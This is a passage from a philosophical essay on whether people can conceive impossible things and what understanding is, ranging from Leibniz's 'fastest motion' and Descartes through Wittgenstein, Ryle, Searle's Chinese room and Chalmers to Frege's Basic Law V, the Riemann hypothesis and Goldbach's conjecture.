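Oliveri argues that this reply concedes too much. For Descartes, the will judges what the intellect presents. If there is no idea of the fastest motion, the intellect has presented nothing, so the will can only be judging the words, and it mistakes their grammatical fit for a fact about an idea. Awareness of one's own clear and distinct perception was supposed to warn the thinker to withhold judgement, but this thinker doesn't know that an idea is missing.

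Descartes also cannot treat the thought of the fastest motion as a true idea applied to the wrong thing. Oliveri discusses a pagan who says that Jupiter exists necessarily. On one interpretation of Descartes, this pagan clearly perceives the idea of God and mistakenly applies it to Jupiter. But if Leibniz is right that there is no idea of the fastest motion, someone who thinks of the fastest motion has no such idea to misapply.

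Descartes has a better reply here than Oliveri allows. On his view, clear and distinct perception compels assent, and people who accept the phrase "the fastest motion" are not compelled to believe that such a motion is possible. They just haven't thought of a reason to doubt it. If they could feel the difference between being unable to doubt something and never having tried, they would have a warning that their perception was not clear and distinct. This reply works only if people are never compelled to believe something false, and Leibniz's own arguments offer some evidence that they sometimes are.

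### What the argument was for

Leibniz was examining a proof of God's existence that Anselm of Canterbury devised in the eleventh century and Descartes later revived. In this proof, God is by definition the most perfect being, and so has every perfection. Existence is a perfection, so God exists.

Leibniz accepted that the conclusion follows, but only if a most perfect being is possible. If a definition contains a contradiction, people can derive opposite conclusions from it, so deriving one of them proves nothing. In his example, someone defines A as "the absolutely necessary beast". Whatever is absolutely necessary exists, so A exists, and we seem to have proved from a definition that an animal exists. That is absurd, so the fault must lie in the definition.

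"The most perfect being" is a superlative, like "the fastest motion" and "the greatest number", and Leibniz thought the other two were impossible. *Leibniz on the Greatest Number and the Greatest Being* (2005) suggests that this resemblance was part of why he worried about whether God is possible. In his notes of 1675 and 1676, he used infinite number as an example of an impossible notion and contrasted it with the most perfect being. He then had to explain why the most perfect being is possible when infinite number is not. Saying that he could think about God would not have been enough, because he could think about the fastest motion too.

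In 1676 Leibniz visited Baruch Spinoza in The Hague and showed him a revised version of the proof. Nachtomy (2014) explains in *Infinité de l’être et infinité du nombre chez Leibniz et Spinoza* that Leibniz wanted to prove that all perfections can belong to one being, not only that the conclusion follows from the premises.

In rough outline, his proof starts from the assumption that every necessary truth is either self-evident or provable. If two perfections, A and B, could not belong to the same thing, their incompatibility would be a necessary truth. It is not self-evident, so it would have to be provable. To prove it, someone would have to analyse A or B and find that one contains the negation of something in the other. But perfections are simple, so nobody can analyse them, and they are purely positive, so they contain no negations. Therefore no two perfections are incompatible, and a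 being with all of them is possible.

*Leibniz and the Possibility of God's Existence* (2008) argues that these assumptions undermine the necessary existence of the kind of God that religious people believe in. A plainer difficulty is that power, knowledge and goodness do not look like simple qualities. Leibniz needs to show either that they are or that God's perfections are something else.

### Checking on paper

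Leibniz's general remedy was to ask "Can I show that this thing is possible?" instead of "Do I have this idea?" He gave two ways to answer. The easier is to find the thing in experience, because whatever exists is possible. The other is to analyse the notion into parts already known to be possible and compatible with one another. If the analysis is complete and no contradiction appears, the thing is possible.

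The most useful real definitions show that a thing is possible by explaining how to produce it. For example, a circle can be defined as the line traced by one end of a taut string while the other end stays pinned to the page. Anyone who doubts that circles are possible can follow the instructions and draw one. By contrast, "the motion faster than every other" is a nominal definition. It lets us recognise the fastest motion if we meet it, but gives no reason to think that such a motion is possible.

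Leibniz used this distinction against Thomas Hobbes, who had claimed that truths are arbitrary because they depend on definitions and people can define words as they like. Leibniz replied that whether a thing is possible doesn't depend on what we choose to call it.

Where a full analysis is out of reach, Leibniz recommended formal proof, in which a conclusion that rests on an openly assumed premise is only as good as that premise. Blaise Pascal had similarly told geometers to define every slightly obscure term and prove every slightly doubtful claim. Leibniz approved but wished that Pascal had said where "slightly" begins. Without that threshold, a thinker has to rely on introspection to judge how obscure a term is.

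Leibniz hoped to extend the method beyond mathematics by designing a universal system of signs. According to *The Universal Characteristic* (2012), he distinguished signs that only represent ideas from signs that people can reason with. He put Egyptian hieroglyphs and the symbols of astronomers and chemists in the first group. Decimal numerals belong to the second. If a shopkeeper adds a column of figures wrongly, the shopkeeper or anyone else can find the mistake by redoing the sum. Symbolic thought is therefore the best protection against its own errors, provided the signs are good enough and somebody checks the work.

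Success with signs doesn't show that there is an idea behind them. Leibniz treated infinite series as if they had a last term, which they don't, and got correct results. Oliveri compares these useful fictions to conceivability errors, though Leibniz knew the last term was a fiction.

His remedy also leaves part of the old problem unsolved, because it does not explain how a thinker would know that they were grasping a simple notion and not just a word for one. A complete analysis ends in simple notions, and Leibniz says that we can know these only intuitively, because they have no parts for words to replace. Scholars disagree about how much intuition he allowed. Oliveri thinks he denied that human minds ever have the kind of pure understanding Descartes described. Viñuela Villa thinks he allowed people intuitive knowledge, but only of simple notions, and that this knowledge completes an analysis.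 If Viñuela Villa is right, Leibniz accepted for simple notions what Descartes had claimed in general. Leibniz declined to say whether people can carry an analysis as far as simple notions, and he thought that they mostly rely on experience.

### How well the examples hold up

Physicists now believe that there is a fastest motion, because under Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) no object or signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. Light moves at that speed, so the fastest motion is possible by Leibniz's rule that whatever exists is possible.

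To see where the proof goes wrong, imagine the 1-metre wheel turning about 45 million times a second, so that the nail moves at 95% of the speed of light. If the longer spoke turned with the wheel and stayed straight, its end would move at 104.5% of the speed of light. Leibniz assumed the spoke could do this, but relativity rules it out. No real spoke would be stiff enough to stay straight, because a push at the hub takes time to reach the far end, so the spoke would bend or break as the wheel sped up. The mathematics magazine Plus describes how the physicist Paul Ehrenfest concluded in 1909 that a body set spinning very fast from rest cannot be perfectly rigid.

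The proof therefore assumes that a long enough spoke can always go faster, which is nearly what it was supposed to prove. Leibniz introduced this step by saying that "anyone can see" it. His conclusion still holds for nails, because nothing made of matter can reach the speed of light, and however fast one nail is moving, another could move a little faster. But this follows from relativity, not from a contradiction in the words "the fastest motion".

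Costantini (2019), in *Leibniz's Argument Against Infinite Number*, sets out a version of Leibniz's argument against a number of all numbers that uses squares instead of even numbers. Squares look much scarcer than whole numbers, since only 10 of the first 100 whole numbers are squares, and only 1,000 of the first million. Yet we can pair every whole number with its square, 1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9 and so on, with none left over on either side. Leibniz concluded that the whole numbers do not form a whole, and that there is no number of them.

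Costantini considers the argument valid. He traces the contradiction to two ways of comparing the sizes of collections: pairing off their members, and checking whether one collection is part of the other. These agree for finite collections but not for infinite ones, so we have to give something up. Leibniz gave up infinite wholes, while Cantor, two centuries later, gave up the principle that a whole is always greater than its part and built a consistent arithmetic of infinite numbers.

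Leibniz could have objected that Cantor was using "number" in a different sense. Milenkovic points out that Leibniz defined a number as a whole made up of units, and did not think that an infinite collection was ever a true whole. By that definition, there is still no number of all the whole numbers. But the definition is a choice about how to use the word, and it doesn't make Cantor's number impossible.

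Leibniz was right about a related phrase, "the greatest number". Costantini notes that Leibniz thought of the number of all finite numbers as the greatest number there could be, and Cantor would have agreed that there is no greatest number. Cantor proved that every collection, finite or infinite, has more sub-collections than members. A collection of 3 things, for example, has 8 sub-collections, counting the empty one and the whole. So for any infinite number there is a greater one, and supposing that one of them is the greatest leads to a contradiction. Yet "the greatest infinite number" is grammatical and sounds possible to many people who have just learned that there are infinite numbers. One good example of a conceivability error is enough for the argument, and this one is better than either of Leibniz's favourites.

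### When the possible looks impossible

Leibniz's failed examples still matter because they are mistakes of the opposite kind. He thought he had proved that two possible things, a fastest motion and a number of all whole numbers, were impossible. He had even tried to prove that a whole is greater than its part, by defining "less" as "equal to a part of the other". This definition works well for finite collections. But if we count collections as equal when we can pair off their members one to one, the squares are both less than the whole numbers and equal to them. The proof works only if nothing can be both. Leibniz had not shown this for infinite collections, so by his own standard the definition still needed a proof of possibility.

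This weakens Descartes' reply, which requires that people are never compelled to assent to something false. The principle about wholes and parts must have seemed as compelling to Leibniz as anything in arithmetic. Descartes could say that Leibniz never perceived its truth clearly and distinctly for infinite collections. But Leibniz was one of the best mathematicians of his century and had thought about the question for years, so if he couldn't tell whether his perception was clear and distinct, the rule is of little use to anyone else.

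The strong reading of Leibniz's argument also faces a difficulty. A student in 1684 might think she has an idea of the fastest motion, then agree that she had only words when her teacher shows her Leibniz's wheel argument. If having an idea requires the thing to be possible, her first report may have been correct and her second was based on a bad proof. Nothing in her mind would settle the matter, since part of the answer depends on how fast things can move. On this definition of an idea, introspection fails because it cannot reveal the universe's speed limit, which has little to do with whether the student understood what she was saying.

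Only Leibniz's remark about memory concerns the student's understanding. She may have used "motion" and "fastest" for years, remembering that she once knew what they meant, without checking whether she could still explain them. She could be wrong in thinking she still can, even when the thing she is talking about is possible. Her teacher would have to ask her to explain the words to find out, and neither a wheel nor a theory of light would help.

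## The view that understanding is an ability, not an inner state

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that "understand" works much more like "can" than like "feel". A teacher who asks a student to explain her words is finding out what the student can do. Wittgenstein thought this tested understanding itself, not just outward signs of something the student could observe directly. If he was right, people who look inward to find out whether they understand are looking for the wrong kind of thing.

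Wittgenstein is puzzled that we seem to grasp a word's meaning in a flash, yet use the word over many years. Whatever comes to mind in the flash would somehow have to settle all that later use. If you hear "cube" and picture a drawing of a cube, the drawing doesn't stop you from calling a triangular prism a cube, because some methods of projection would make it fit a prism. You might also picture the correct method of projection, perhaps as two cubes joined by lines, but people could apply that diagram in more than one way too. So two people could have the same thing in mind and mean different things by the word. Descartes had already said that a mental image isn't what makes a thought be about a chiliagon. Wittgenstein's argument also applies to anything else that might come to mind, including a rule or a formula.

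### "Now I can go on!"

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to write the whole numbers. The pupil copies the first few rows from the teacher and eventually continues by himself. There is no particular number he has to reach before we can say that he understands. Wittgenstein argues that even if understanding is an inner state that produces the right answers, and writing the numbers only applies it, we would still use the pupil's answers to decide whether he was in that state.

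Later the teacher asks the same pupil to keep adding 2. He does so correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. He may have felt as sure of the rule as his classmates did, and his experience of writing 2, 4, 6 may have been the same as theirs.

In another example, one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while a second person, B, watches and suddenly says, "Now I can go on!" B may have tried the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, which fits these numbers, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the next number must be 29 + 12 = 41. Perhaps B recognised the series, or felt a slight catch of breath at how easy it was. B might even continue the series without any special thought or feeling. We would say that B understood in all these cases, so none of these experiences is necessary for understanding.

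They are not sufficient either. The formula could occur to someone who remembers it from a poster and does not know that *n* stands for a number's place in the series. That person has the same formula in mind as B but cannot continue the series.

A defender of cognitive phenomenology, such as Pitt, could object that this list leaves out the most important item, the experience of understanding itself. Wittgenstein replies that even if we found something that happened in every case of understanding, it would not follow that this was the understanding. If B had this experience and then wrote 40, 53 and 7, we would normally say that B had been wrong about being able to go on. Sometimes we might say instead that B could have continued a moment ago but no longer can. Wittgenstein accepts that we say both kinds of thing, but we choose between them by looking at the circumstances, such as whether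 B has learned algebra or whether somebody interrupted.

Wittgenstein also points out that understanding doesn't last in the way that experiences do. If someone has been in pain continuously since yesterday, we can ask when the pain eased. But it would be odd to ask whether someone who has understood a word since yesterday has understood it continuously. This is less of a problem for Bourget, who agrees that a sleeper's grasp is only a disposition. He and Wittgenstein disagree about the moment when someone "gets it".

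Wittgenstein's argument still allows experience to count as evidence of understanding. He says that B is entitled to say "I can go on" when he thinks of the formula only if thinking of such formulas is connected with continuing the series, which he says it obviously is. A feeling of understanding could be a good sign in the same way, but people would have to learn how far to trust it from their successes and failures, not from the feeling itself.

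### Ryle on knowing how

Wittgenstein was reluctant to replace the theory he attacked with another, but Gilbert Ryle was less so. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something, and he counted understanding as part of knowing how. A boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't follow them in a game doesn't know how to play. If he keeps to legal moves and protests when his opponent cheats, he does know how, even if he can't state the rules. He needs some of the same competence to follow someone else's game.

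Ryle argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then applying it. Considering a rule is itself something people can do well or badly. If doing it well required considering another rule first, nobody could ever start.

On this view, the pupil who multiplies 1,003 by 997 with an algebraic shortcut need not be missing anything. If she knows when the shortcut works, and doesn't try it on 1,003 times 1,003, she understands what she is doing. Blind thought is a failure of understanding only when the thinker could not do what the signs require. Leibniz held part of this view, since he used "idea" for a standing ability in the *Discourse on Metaphysics*.

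### What a thinker can still say

An ability is not an episode in the mind, so introspection cannot find it. Yet people can often say with authority what they are able to do. An adult who is asked whether they know the alphabet will say yes at once, without reciting it or checking for a feeling. They are nearly always right, because they have used it for years. Wittgenstein suggests that we treat "Now I can go on" as a signal rather than a description of a mental state. We judge whether the speaker was right to give it by what they do next.

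A person can sincerely say that they understand and be wrong. Someone may be certain that they remember a tune, then start to sing it and get stuck. Wittgenstein also mentions a person who thought they knew what "relative" and "absolute" motion meant and then realised that they didn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who thought she understood a subject until she saw her grade. If understanding were a feeling, it would be strange for her to treat a grade as evidence that she never had it.

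B can also run a private test by working out the next number silently before speaking. Nobody else can observe this, so B has an advantage over onlookers. But B learns from doing the sum, and could learn the same thing by doing it on paper.

This suggests that people's authority about their own understanding should be weakest when they have never had to test it. Someone who has multiplied for years has good reason to say that they can multiply, but someone who has only heard and repeated "the fastest motion" may feel just as confident without ever having had to do anything with the phrase that could have shown them they were wrong.

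### Grasp as drawing the right inferences

Most recent accounts of grasping resemble Ryle's view. Bourget groups them as the *inferential theory*, on which a person grasps a proposition to the extent that their thought of it has the right inferential connections to their other mental states. Jonathan Kvanvig connects grasping with being able to answer a range of questions. Stephen Grimm thinks it involves being able to anticipate how some parts of a system would behave if others were different. For example, a pupil who grasps why the angles of a chiliagon add up as they do can say that one more side would add another 180 degrees.

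Bourget objects that nobody has said which inferences count. If we measure a person's grasp of a proposition by the proportion of its consequences that they can infer, nobody would grasp anything, because every proposition has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many inferences. Someone who could draw a million of them would cover 0.1% of the first billion consequences and 0.0001% of the first trillion, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero as more consequences are counted. If we instead count what a perfect reasoner could infer, everyone would fully grasp whatever they could think, because a perfect reasoner could infer every consequence.

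An ability theorist can reject this way of measuring grasp. Nobody could study every possible chess position, but we still say that people know how to play chess. Teachers decide which questions matter for a subject, and Wittgenstein thought there was no exact point at which the pupil had mastered the series. This makes the theory vague, but so is the everyday distinction between understanding something well and badly.

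Bourget's counterexamples are harder to answer. In one, he knows the Sun's volume in cubic kilometres. He can infer from it that the Sun's radius is more than 100,000 kilometres, that the Sun is bigger than his house, and so on indefinitely, but he still doesn't seem to grasp how big the Sun is. Similarly, a person who has never seen colours could learn enough about them to draw more inferences than most sighted people can, without grasping what red is. So inferential ability does not seem to be sufficient for grasping.

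The ability theorist could answer that these people lack other abilities. The person who has never seen colours cannot recognise red or imagine it. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis said much the same about Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. On their view, she gains abilities but learns no new facts when she first sees red. A volume ten times as large for the Sun might seem no different to Bourget, but a good astronomer would spot the mistake, because it would give the Sun a radius of about 1.5 million kilometres instead of about 700,000. Bourget could reply that the astronomer has only learned to handle two numerals instead of one. That reply would rely on his impression that he doesn't grasp the size, which an ability theorist need not accept as conclusive.

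Bourget also argues that inferential ability is not necessary. He thinks that you grasp the shape of the page or screen in front of you perfectly just by seeing it, even if you cannot work out that two identical triangles would make the same rectangle. Somebody very weak at logic might not even infer that the shape is identical to itself. But this person could presumably still recognise the shape later, trace it, or notice if a corner were missing. It is much less obvious that someone who stares at the page and can do none of these things grasps its shape.

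Bourget takes another example from Peter Lipton and Michael Strevens. Someone plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, and comes to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. They cannot put this into words and have to demonstrate it with the model. Bourget concludes that grasping doesn't take much reasoning. The example poses little problem for Ryle's view, though, because he insisted that people can know how to do things they cannot explain, and demonstrating the motion is an ability.

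Bourget also objects that if grasping a danger just is being disposed to act on it, then it is circular to say that Jane, the smoker, quit because she grasped the danger. This seems hasty, because her colleague's illness could explain why she acquired the disposition, which could then explain why she refuses a cigarette the following week.

These objections count against a theory limited to inference. A broader theory that includes recognising and picturing things can answer most of them, but the ability to picture something is an ability to have a certain experience. The more such abilities the theory includes, the less it differs from Bourget's own view that grasping something is experiencing it.

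### The man in the Chinese room

A thought experiment by John Searle seems to show that someone can have all the right outward abilities without understanding, and that they would know they didn't understand. Searle presented it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in response to Yale researchers whose computer program answered questions about stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story didn't say so. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the stories.

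Searle proposes to test a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes. He knows no Chinese, and he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside regard some of the symbols as stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well. He understands the English stories, but he says it is "quite obvious" that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

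The argument rests on the man's knowledge that he doesn't understand. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, says that it works only if understanding is a conscious state whose presence or absence a person can truthfully report. Normally nobody can look into another mind to see whether it understands. But if understanding is just running the right program, then anything that runs the program must understand, whatever it is made of. Searle can therefore run the program himself and report whether he understands. Harnad calls this way of checking "Searle's Periscope".

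However, the man can tell without introspection that he doesn't understand Chinese. He can't say in English what the Chinese stories are about, or point to a hamburger when he sees the Chinese word for one. An ability theorist can agree that he doesn't understand, because the man can do only a small part of what Chinese speakers do. The room is a poor test of whether understanding is an ability or an experience, since the man seems to lack both.

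The Chinese room is also an easy case for introspection. To the man, Chinese writing is "meaningless squiggles", and he knows that he never learned the language. Even if he is right that he doesn't understand Chinese, that is no reason to think he would notice when a fluent English phrase, such as "the fastest motion", has no idea behind it.

The most common objection is the *systems reply*, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and his notes. Even if he doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system may. Searle finds it absurd that a man plus some bits of paper could understand what the man does not. He also answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

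But something can go on in a person without the person being able to report it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Jack Copeland's reply that parts of our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve them ourselves. David Cole imagines someone asking questions in Chinese such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about Searle or draw on his memories or beliefs. Cole argues that if running the program did create understanding, it would belong to someone other than Searle, even if both used the same brain. John Haugeland similarly argues that Searle asks what it would be like to carry out the steps that are supposed to produce a mind, which may be quite unlike having that mind.

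On this objection, the man's introspection covers only one part of the system. He can report that *he* finds no understanding of Chinese, but he can't tell by introspection whether there is understanding elsewhere in the system. Searle replies that the supposed Chinese-speaking part would know only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. But he is describing the Chinese-speaking part as it looks to the English speaker, and the two sides disagree about whether it looks the same from its own point of view, if it has one.

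Searle has a stronger point when he says that his critics' only reason to believe in this second understander is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough was the original question. Harnad also thinks it far-fetched that memorising meaningless symbols would create a second mind in someone's head, though he admits that Searle's argument is not a proof. The objection shows that the man's introspection cannot settle whether the system understands, but it gives no reason to think that the system does.

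Searle said we should "always insist on the first-person point of view". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Daniel Dennett and others saw this as a sign of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. Searle denied being a dualist, since he thought brains cause consciousness. He insisted on the first-person view because he thought the mind consists of conscious experience. A follower of Wittgenstein would reject that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines a person who answers "12" when asked for the sum of 5 and 7, but who consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If everything the person says and does fits the question about 5 and 7, a follower of Wittgenstein would say that they understood it and that the stray experience doesn't matter. Searle would have to say that they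 misunderstood, even though nobody could ever tell.

### Thinking without senses

Some critics of Searle accept that the man in the room cannot understand Chinese but think that a robot with cameras and arms could, by connecting the symbols with things in the world. Others have argued on similar grounds that language models cannot think, because they have no senses. Chalmers (2023) rejects this argument in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*. He argues that a lack of senses would not prevent language models from thinking, though he doesn't try to show that they do think.

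Chalmers asks us to imagine a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has no mental imagery and has never been able to sense anything. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, the floating man, who comes into existence fully formed and suspended in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought that this man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers begins with arithmetic, where a pure thinker might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He sees no contradiction in this, and he holds that we should accept something as possible if it seems conceivable and we find no reason to think otherwise.

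He then looks for such reasons. One would be that every concept is partly made up of sensory experience. This is plausible for the concept of red, but much less so for the concept of two. Another would be that all thought depends on connections with the thinker's surroundings. Thoughts about water may depend on them, but it is hard to see why thoughts about addition must. He accepts that some thought depends on the senses or the environment but finds little reason to believe that all of it does.

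A pure thinker still could not fully grasp what red or loud means, and it could think about space only mathematically. It could perhaps prove theorems about chiliagons without knowing what a triangle looks like.

If pure thinkers can grasp arithmetic, McSweeney's theory faces a problem, because on her account grasping means matching a thought with something that perception or imagination presents. She would have to find something nonsensory to match arithmetical thoughts with. Leibniz's view that abstract thought always comes with images of signs would also be false of pure thinkers. Pitt and Bourget can accept pure thinkers if understanding can be an experience without images or inner speech, as Pitt already believes. Bourget would have more to explain, since his student Sue grasps her abstract claim largely by talking it through to herself, and a pure thinker has no inner voice.

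The inferential theory fits pure thinkers best, because a being could draw inferences without seeing or imagining anything. Wittgenstein's approach fits them less well. As Chalmers defines them, pure thinkers have no inputs or outputs, so nobody could teach one to continue a series or check whether it continued correctly. A follower of Wittgenstein might doubt that such a being could understand anything.

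Chalmers says that his arguments are quick and far from conclusive, and he allows that science may discover a link between thought and sensation. His case also starts from the fact that a pure thinker seems conceivable. This doesn't show that one really is conceivable, since the fastest motion also seemed conceivable to Leibniz until he thought about the wheel.

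## Whether people conceive impossible things or only seem to

Leibniz's argument against Descartes needs the premise that nobody can have an idea of something impossible. Later discoveries overturned Leibniz's own example of an impossible thing, the fastest motion, so testing the premise requires an example they are unlikely to overturn. The German logician Gottlob Frege supplied one by accident when he built a system of arithmetic on a principle that turned out to be contradictory.

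### Frege's law

Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic alone. The first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893) contains an axiom he called Basic Law V. In terms of sets, the law is that two conditions pick out the same set exactly when the same things satisfy both. For instance, "polygon with three sides" and "polygon with three angles" pick out the same set. The law sounds harmless, but it assumes that every condition picks out a set.

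In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the condition "is not a member of itself". Most sets meet it. The set of all teaspoons is not a teaspoon, so it is not a member of itself. The set of all things that are *not* teaspoons isn't a teaspoon either, so it is a member of itself. If every condition picks out a set, there must be a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves. Call it *R*, and ask whether *R* is a member of itself:

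- Suppose it is. Every member of *R* meets the condition of not being a member of itself, so *R* is not a member of itself.
- Suppose it isn't. Then *R* meets the condition, and *R* contains every set that does, so *R* is a member of itself.

In symbols, *x* ∈ *R* if and only if *x* ∉ *x*, and putting *R* in place of *x* gives *R* ∈ *R* if and only if *R* ∉ *R*. There can be no such set, so Law V is false. Mathematicians later rebuilt set theory so that a condition can only select members from an existing set. Since then, only a few philosophers who think that some contradictions are true have accepted that *R* exists.

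Frege was a careful thinker who had invented a notation so that he could write out every step of a proof and leave nothing to intuition. He did have doubts about Basic Law V. In his 1893 foreword he named it as the only place where he expected a dispute, and after Russell's letter he wrote that he had always admitted to himself that it was less self-evident than his other axioms. A defender of introspection could say that he had noticed something missing. But he had also called the law purely logical and built on it for years, so whatever he noticed did not tell him whether the law was contradictory or true but unfamiliar.

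If Leibniz's premise is right, Frege had only words for the sets he thought he was describing. Yet he used the law to prove things, and he understood Russell's objection as soon as he read it. Someone who had merely memorised the law could not have followed the objection. Leibniz could answer that Frege had ideas of a set, a condition and membership, and discovered in 1902 that they don't combine as he had supposed. That is a fair description of what happened, but it implies that there was very little Frege failed to understand.

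*Conceivability and possibility* (Berto and Schoonen, 2017) gives two arguments that contradictory sentences have content. The first is that an intelligible sentence stays intelligible when "not" is put into it, and that two intelligible sentences joined with "and" make another intelligible sentence. "This table is round" is intelligible, so "This table is round and this table is not round" is too, although it could never be true.

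Their other argument comes from W. V. Quine. Mathematicians often prove something by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction, and they could hardly reason from a meaningless assumption. Quine added that, as Alonzo Church proved in 1936, there is no general method for testing whether sentences are contradictory. If contradictions were meaningless, there would therefore be no general method for telling whether a string of signs made sense, even to oneself.

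Leibniz could accept all this, because he granted that we understand "the fastest motion" and denied only that we have an idea of it. But Church's result also limits Leibniz's remedy of checking for contradictions on paper. A systematic search will eventually find a logical contradiction if there is one, but no method can always confirm that there is none. If having an idea depends on the absence of contradiction, sometimes nobody could tell by introspection or calculation whether a person had the idea.

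### A zero off the critical line

Frege believed his law, but mathematicians have also spent a great deal of time on descriptions they thought were probably false, and one of these recently turned out to be impossible. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers. Its inputs are complex numbers, which we can treat as points on a plane. Riemann conjectured that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from a "trivial" set, lie on the line with real part 1/2, called the critical line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

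On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean community and the developers of its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. It reported that the code compiled, that its theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independent programs accepted the reasoning. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so a nontrivial zero of the zeta function off the critical line was impossible even while people wondered whether one existed.

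Mathematicians who considered such a zero could picture it as a dot to the right of the line on a diagram, but the dot would look the same whatever the function did there. They also had a description of the zero that they understood in detail. They knew that a zero with real part 0.7 would have a partner with real part 0.3, because zeros off the line would come in pairs on either side of it, and that the number of primes up to *x* would then eventually stray from its expected value by amounts that grow roughly like *x*^0.7 instead of the square root of *x*. In 1933 Max Deuring assumed that the hypothesis was false and deduced that only finitely many number systems of a certain kind have unique factorisation into primes. His reasoning was sound and his conclusion is true, though the situation he assumed could not exist.

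If grasp is the ability to draw the right inferences, these mathematicians grasped the description very well. But none of them could say where the zero was. By 2021 other mathematicians had used computers to confirm that every nontrivial zero up to a height of 3 trillion lies on the line, so anyone who picked a definite spot off the line below that height would have picked one where the function isn't zero. They were considering only the idea that there was a zero *somewhere* off the line, which is closer to supposing than to having a situation in mind. The same was true when they considered the hypothesis itself, since nobody could check infinitely many zeros one by one, so the possible case and the impossible one didn't differ in this respect.

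The proof has not changed this much. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on the day of the announcement that nobody yet understood the proof's many steps. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained in the column that a proof in code concentrates on manipulating symbols and doesn't explain *why* the theorem is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, expected an arduous journey to a rigorous human understanding in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Mathematicians have therefore learned through what Leibniz would have called blind thought that the zero is impossible, on a far larger scale than he could have managed. A number theorist who thinks about such a zero today has much the same definitions and consequences in mind as a month before the proof.

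### The stock example

Philosophers who discuss this question usually use the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (20, for example, is 3 + 17). Christian Goldbach proposed it in 1742, and as of December 2026 no one has proved or disproved it.

*GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that mathematicians working with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Sums such as 20 = 8 + 12 count, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 is 2 × 2 × 3. Primes have one prime factor each, so Goldbach's conjecture would imply this version, but this version doesn't imply Goldbach's conjecture.

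The conjecture is useful here because it is still open. Either it or its negation is impossible, and a person who understands it can consider both with equal ease. If people can have ideas only of possible things, that person has an idea in one case and mere words in the other. No mathematician has been able to tell which is which by comparing the two thoughts.

A reader can also be wrong about which statement a string of signs expresses. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a statement in Lean that resembles Goldbach's conjecture but uses a kind of subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. Because 6 − 20 then equals 0, the pair 3 and 3 counts as a solution for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Six proof-checking programs correctly accepted a proof of this statement, which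 is true but isn't Goldbach's conjecture. A reader who mistook it for the conjecture could have found the error more easily and much more reliably by trying the number 20 than by introspecting.

### Three accounts of imagining the impossible

David Hume called it an established maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". If he was right, people who say they have imagined something impossible must be mistaken about what they imagined. Impossible figures are a good test because they seem to show something impossible.

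The Penrose triangle, which Lionel and Roger Penrose published in 1958, is a drawing of three straight beams that appear to meet at right angles and form a closed triangle. The angles of a triangle in ordinary space add up to 180 degrees, but three right angles add up to 270, so no such object could exist. If you cover any one corner, the rest looks like an ordinary object.

Saul Kripke held that many people who seem to imagine something impossible are imagining something possible and misdescribing it. He argued, for example, that a particular wooden lectern could not have been made of ice. People who think they can imagine that same lectern made of ice are imagining a different lectern in its place. Similarly, people who think they can imagine water that isn't H₂O are imagining another clear, tasteless liquid and calling it water.

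This explanation works quite well for the Penrose triangle. A sculptor can join three beams, leaving a gap between two of the ends, so that from one viewpoint they look just like the drawing. Perhaps people who seem to see an impossible triangle have imagined a possible object like this and misdescribed it as closed. But people who have walked round such a sculpture know about the gap and aren't confusing it with a closed triangle, and it still looks closed to them from the right spot.

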